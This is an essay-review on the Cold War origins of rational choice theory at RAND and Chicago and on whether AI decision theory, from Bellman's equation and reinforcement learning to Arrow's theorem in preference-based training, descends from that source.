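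Milton Friedman, George Stigler and their colleagues developed the other tradition at the University of Chicago after the war, with modest support from private foundations. They relied on price theory, which explains behaviour by the costs and incomes people face, and they judged a theory by its predictions. If a city doubles its parking fines, an economist of this school predicts that fewer drivers will park illegally, and then counts the illegally parked cars. If the prediction holds, it hardly matters whether the drivers' preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Friedman complained that the more mathematical approach produced "formal models of imaginary worlds".

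Security rules widened the gap. Herbert Simon, a Chicago graduate who later worked with the axiomatic theorists, recalled that the university's reputation for tolerating radicals meant its graduates always faced a full investigation before they could get clearance. Foka-Kavalieraki finds no discussion of Friedman or Gary Becker in Amadae's book and takes this as a sign that Chicago was indeed separate. She also agrees with Amadae that the axiomatic theory was more than a refinement of marginalist economics.

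Buchanan is hard to place in this division. He is one of the three central figures in Amadae's story about RAND, but Foka-Kavalieraki assigns him to the Chicago tradition. He took his doctorate at Chicago under the economist Frank Knight, and Tullock graduated from its law school. If both men belong to that tradition, Amadae's book does include part of it, and her "rational choice liberalism" combines work from RAND and Chicago.

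This matters for her thesis because the two groups had different politics. Buchanan made the explicit case for markets over voting. The Cowles Commission, where Arrow worked out his theorem, was further to the left. Friedman's biographer Lanny Ebenstein, quoted by Foka-Kavalieraki, placed its members "somewhere between Keynes and Lange". Oskar Lange was a socialist who thought planners could imitate a market. Amadae may be right that RAND and its associates developed much of the formal theory, even if much of the enthusiasm for markets came from Chicago and from Buchanan's colleagues in Virginia.

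But Foka-Kavalieraki goes too far in writing that there was "no connection" between the traditions. The Cowles Commission had its offices at the University of Chicago until 1955, and Friedman often went to its seminars. He also wrote on expected utility with the statistician L. J. Savage. Armen Alchian worked for RAND for many years and was a price theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Foka-Kavalieraki counts among Chicago's outposts. Even the suppressed report was co-written by a former RAND economist, William Meckling. The traditions look like two styles of work, and a fair number of people knew both. Herfeld divides the field further, describing rational choice theories as a changing set of approaches and asking critics to judge each by the purpose for which its users built it.

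### The politics of the mathematics

Erickson argued in 2015 that game theory has no fixed ideological content. In a passage quoted by Weintraub, he describes it as a cluster of metaphors, notations, axioms and techniques connected "as a result of accidents of history". Mathematicians at RAND used it to study duels between aircraft, while Anatol Rapoport and other behavioural scientists at the University of Michigan used it to study how conflicts might end. The Michigan researchers ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Rapoport came to oppose Kahn and the nuclear strategists, and members of the Michigan group helped lead a teach-in against the Vietnam War.

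Biologists then found a use for game theory that involved no reasoning at all. John Maynard Smith and George Price published "The Logic of Animal Conflict" in 1973. In a simple version of their idea, animals compete for food worth 4 units of reproductive success. "Hawks" always fight, and "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, one gets the food and the other suffers an injury that costs it 10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0, while two doves get 2 each. If p is the share of hawks in the population, the average results are:

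- Hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p
- Dove: 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two are equal when p is 0.4. Hawks leave more offspring than doves when their share is below 40% and fewer when it is above, so the population settles at 40% hawks without any animal calculating anything. Peter Hammerstein and Reinhard Selten later showed that such a stable state is a special case of Nash's equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Some economists and political scientists took up the biologists' version because it did not require people to reason so well.

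Amadae can accept most of this. Her evidence shows what particular theorists did with the mathematics, and their uses could be liberal even if the mathematics was not. Erickson's point is also more convincing for game theory than for public choice theory, which adds specific assumptions about the motives of voters and officials. His history does rule out inferring the politics of Arrow, Buchanan or Riker from their formal tools alone.

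Two years earlier, in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Erickson and five co-authors had identified an assumption that many of these researchers did share, that one can state rationality as a finite set of rules and apply them without judgment. They called it Cold War rationality. The rules might be strategies in a game, consistency conditions on a person's preferences, or a formula that replaces a doctor's opinion. One of their cases is the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, which took 14% of the Air Force's budget and gave its planners a reason to schedule by calculation. Weintraub quotes them as writing that the appeal of such rules was "to tame the terrors of decisions too consequential" for ordinary human reason.

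Amadae's story ends with rational choice liberalism as the new foundation of a victorious West, while theirs ends with Cold War rationality fragmenting from the 1970s onwards. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how far people's judgments depart from its rules, and funding for large interdisciplinary projects ran out. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Nash's equilibrium was spreading through economics in the same years. Individual theories could prosper in university departments after the common project had broken up. By then, as Weintraub relates, researchers who had once argued across disciplines and advised the Pentagon were talking mostly to specialists in their own fields.

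## Does the decision theory used in AI come from the same source?

Amadae's 2003 book is a history of social science and political thought, and none of its eight chapters is about computers or artificial intelligence. The "decision technologies" in its first chapter are the methods that RAND's analysts took to the Pentagon. Using the book to explain AI therefore means extending it, as Amadae has since done. This is worth trying because RAND's staff worked out several techniques that AI researchers still use. In some cases, AI researchers took over a method developed at RAND. In others, RAND and AI researchers both drew on older work, or their methods are merely similar.

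### Bellman's equation

Dynamic programming is the clearest case of AI decision theory that comes directly from RAND. In the summer of 1949 Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician consulting at RAND, asked Edwin Paxson what RAND was interested in. Paxson, who led the failed bomber study, suggested multistage decision processes, in which each choice changes the situation for the next. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's recollections of what followed. One early problem, the "gold mining equation", came from the analysis of repeated military strikes.

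Not all of these recollections are reliable. Bellman claimed that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson, who hated the word "research". But Wilson took office only in 1953, after Bellman had begun publishing under that name. The theory's purpose is better documented. Bellman (1954) wrote in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that it was created to treat the mathematical problems of multistage decisions.

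Its central equation, in the notation now usual in AI, is:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action and R is the immediate reward. P is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards. The value of a state is what the best action in it will bring, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next.

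Suppose a robot can take a reward of 5 and stop, or move on with an 80% chance of reaching a state worth 10 at the next step and a 20% chance of reaching one worth nothing. With a discount of 0.9, moving on is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so the robot should move on, and that is the value of its present state. One can then work backwards. An earlier state that pays 1 and always leads to this one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps make over a million sequences, but the equation only requires comparing the actions available in each state.

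Bellman realized that the solution to such a problem is "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do", which he called a policy. Reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, is largely a search for good policies. Its main addition is that the program can work without being given the probabilities beforehand. Suppose the robot's estimate of the value of moving on is 7.2, and after each attempt it shifts the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. A success is worth 9 after discounting, so it raises the estimate by 0.18. A failure lowers it by 0.72. With four successes for every failure, the changes cancel out, and the estimate stays near the value that Bellman's equation gives.

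Reinforcement learning has other roots too. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as one of the earliest ideas in AI and mentions electromechanical learning devices such as Claude Shannon's maze-runner. The US National Science Foundation lists RAND's dynamic programming beside university research on random processes that it funded. RAND contributed a theory of what the best policy is, but the idea that a machine might learn from reward came from elsewhere.

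### Stochastic games and the Logic Theorist

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a similar theory for two opponents. In his "stochastic games", the reward and the next state depend on what both players do, and each state has a value that either player can secure against the other. With only one player, the model reduces to the kind of problem Bellman studied. Bellman cited the paper a year later in *The theory of dynamic programming*, and in the 1990s AI researchers adopted Shapley's model for programs that learn alongside other learning programs. This part of AI comes directly from game theory, but its link to RAND is less clear. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, counts Shapley among RAND's full-time and associated staff, but he published the paper from Princeton.

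RAND's part in the Logic Theorist is much clearer. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND created the program with Herbert Simon of what is now Carnegie Mellon University. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* describes it as usually regarded as the birth of AI. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it ran on RAND's computer and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It found a better proof than the book's for one theorem.

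But the program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for known results that might lead to it in a few steps, and did not maximize anything. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the June 1956 RAND paper in which Newell and Simon introduced the program, contrasted such heuristics, or rules of thumb, with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. Simon had already argued that people have only "bounded rationality". Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a price she has set, because she cannot foresee every later offer. *Herbert Simon*, from *This Could Be Important*, describes his principle as directly opposed to the economists' all-knowing chooser.

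In 2018, Amadae nevertheless included bounded rationality among the Cold War's decision technologies. This is right as institutional history, since Simon and Newell met at RAND. But it obscures a disagreement that matters for describing what the early AI programs did, and that the field has never settled, over whether to calculate the best choice or find one that is good enough.

### Expected utility as a standard for machines

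Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, presents the rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. RAND and AI both drew on earlier work for this idea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are older than RAND, and another line of the theory began with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930.

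Ramsey showed how to infer a person's beliefs as well as her values from her choices. If she will pay up to $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and she values each of those dollars equally, she must think the chance of rain is 30%. L. J. Savage built a full set of axioms on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An AI system needs a theory like this because the true odds are seldom known. Savage had done statistical work for the military during the Second World War, but Ramsey's contribution came too early to have had anything to do with the Cold War.

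The textbook standard assumes that working out the best action takes no effort. Halpern and Pass (2014) show in *Algorithmic Rationality* that if computation lowers a player's payoff, some games no longer have a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, both players should normally choose at random. But if choosing at random takes effort, a player facing a random opponent would save that effort by always playing rock. The opponent would then switch to paper, the first player to scissors, and so on without end. Engineers also have to limit computation. Compilers, for example, translate code into instructions a machine can run. Kun (2026), a programmer who works on them, points out that compiler writers can measure success exactly but still rely mostly on heuristics, because optimizing a whole program would take too long.

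In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tested whether today's language models behave like expected utility maximizers. They repeatedly asked models to choose which of two outcomes was preferable, and looked for a single set of utilities that would predict the answers. Larger models were more consistent, with fewer circular preferences. They also valued lotteries at close to the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, as the theory requires. Nobody had written a utility function into these systems. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

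This resemblance emerged in training and may be shallower than it looks. A model forced to choose will give an answer even where it has no settled preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural preferences varied considerably with the format of the question. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of how a system will act when given a task.

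### Arrow's conditions in AI training

Arrow's theorem came into AI by a more recent route. To train a language model on human feedback, developers typically show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores combine many people's preferences into one ranking, which is the problem Arrow studied.

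Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C in the circular pattern of Condorcet's voters. No scores can reproduce their majority preferences, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu, Long, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model cannot represent a group's preferences if they contain such a cycle. In the model of preferences they studied, cycles are almost certain when there are many possible answers.

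Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual training method in effect settles these conflicts with the Borda count, a points system like the one that breaks Arrow's independence condition. Whether answer A outscores answer B can then depend on which other answers the raters saw.

Some researchers avoid the single score by returning to game theory. They treat training as a zero-sum game between two models, in which each wins when a rater prefers its answer. With the three raters above, the solution is to give A, B and C equally often. Against a rival that always answers A, this mixture draws when it gives A, wins two raters of three when it gives C, and wins one of three when it gives B. On average it wins exactly half the time, counting a draw as half a win, and the same holds against B or C. The drawback is that users who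 ask the same question get different answers.

This is the most direct link between present-day AI and a central figure in Amadae's book. But AI researchers borrowed Arrow's ideas openly, some seventy years later, to compare training methods, and that comparison doesn't involve the argument over capitalism and communism.

### Amadae's later position

Amadae, who now directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives her fullest recent statement on AI in *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), an 8 January podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry. She argues that people invented game theory and then came to see it as a discovery about human nature. She says AI is "programmed to be a strategic rational actor". When governments already see AI as a race for dominance, such systems will keep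 giving them the same logic back. Tristan Harris, one of the hosts, made the broader claim that AI is "like the maximization of game theory logic", as the Center's *The World That Game Theory Built* shows.

Amadae disputes three assumptions she finds in game theory: that everything of value is scarce, that people are strategic competitors by nature, and that there is no alternative, because anyone who declines to compete will lose.

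The point about scarcity fits badly with Amadae's own earlier work, which contrasted the marginalists, who assumed scarce means, with von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose chooser needs no budget. Game theory also doesn't require one player's gain to be another's loss. For example, two friends who want only to end up in the same café are playing a game that both can win.

Her complaint about measurement is more persuasive. In StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a transcript of the episode, she objects that von Neumann could always force someone to choose, even between two children in a fire, and then infer their values from the choice. She describes the method fairly, and a parent's choice in a fire may reveal very little about how much the parent values each child. *Utility Engineering* applied much the same method to language models.

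The mathematics is less tied to competition than Amadae allows. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation might give each player 3 and mutual betrayal 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. A player who cares only about her own gain does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if each player cares about the other's gain as much as her own, she values each outcome at the sum of both gains. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to her and betraying a cooperator only 5. Cooperating with a betrayer is worth 5 and betraying one is worth 2, so she should cooperate whatever the other does.

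Even selfish players can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Betraying a partner who will then never cooperate again is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 14 in all. Amadae reports that her students in Finland cooperate when she teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma. She calls these exercises simulations rather than experiments. They are evidence against a view of human nature that many people associate with game theory, but not against the theory itself.

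As an alternative, she recommends asking whether you would cooperate if the other person had already done so. If both players would, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where mutual cooperation is stable once each trusts the other. So her alternative also fits within game theory.

Some AI is programmed as a strategic actor. Libratus, which beat professional poker players in 2017, computed an approximation to a Nash equilibrium. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict text that people have written, including promises, apologies and criticism of game theory. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, drawing on Simon, compares AI models with markets and bureaucracies as systems that process a society's information. But developers now also train language models heavily by reward, and the more they do so, the better Amadae's description fits. The arms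 race is a separate matter, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, which do not reason strategically.

### Understanding, promises and harm

Amadae made a stronger case in her 2018 chapter, where she mainly objects that game theory has no place for understanding. She argues that one can follow the rules of Cold War rationality without understanding what they are for, so it makes no difference in principle whether a person or a machine follows them. Adding concern for others to the utilities does not answer this objection, because the agent still only calculates.

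She illustrates what is missing with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A being who can read intentions offers you a million dollars if you intend, today, to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you need to drink. Standard rational agents know that by then they will have no reason to drink, so they cannot form the intention and get nothing. People who keep their word because they gave it can do better. Some philosophers have proposed theories on which a rational agent would carry out the plan, but these require changing the standard theory.

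In an interview for Weird Economies' *The Game at War with the World*, Amadae adds that game theory drops the harm principle of classical liberalism, the rule that people may do as they please so long as they do not harm others. A utility function can count harm as a loss, but a large enough gain will outweigh any finite loss. Someone who refuses every gamble that risks an innocent death, however small the risk, violates the continuity axiom, so the axiom rules out an absolute prohibition on such gambles. Most people accept small risks to others whenever they drive, so the axiom is not absurd.

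### The argument from origins

A 2024 essay in Boston Review asks what less militaristic kind of technology might have emerged if early AI research, some of it backed by RAND, had not been built around reaching fixed goals. This is a good historical question, but a theory's military origin does not show that it is false.

A theory's origins may instead help to explain which questions it leaves out. RAND's analysts worked for a client and looked for the best way to reach an objective, so they had little use for a theory of who should set that objective. Bellman's equation likewise starts from a reward that someone has already chosen. Bellman saw this limitation. Asked why mathematics could not solve society's problems, he answered in part that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

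Recht (2026) develops this point in *The Irrational Decision*, a history of the wartime mathematics behind modern computing. According to Kun's review, Recht argues that optimization suits problems with a clear, measurable and stable objective that the people concerned accept as good enough, while other decisions need judgment and moral argument. Kun largely agrees, but objects that most of Recht's examples have little to do with computers and could have gone wrong just as easily on paper.

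The same objection limits what RAND's history can explain. Ramsey had no military sponsor, and his theory also takes a person's ends as given.
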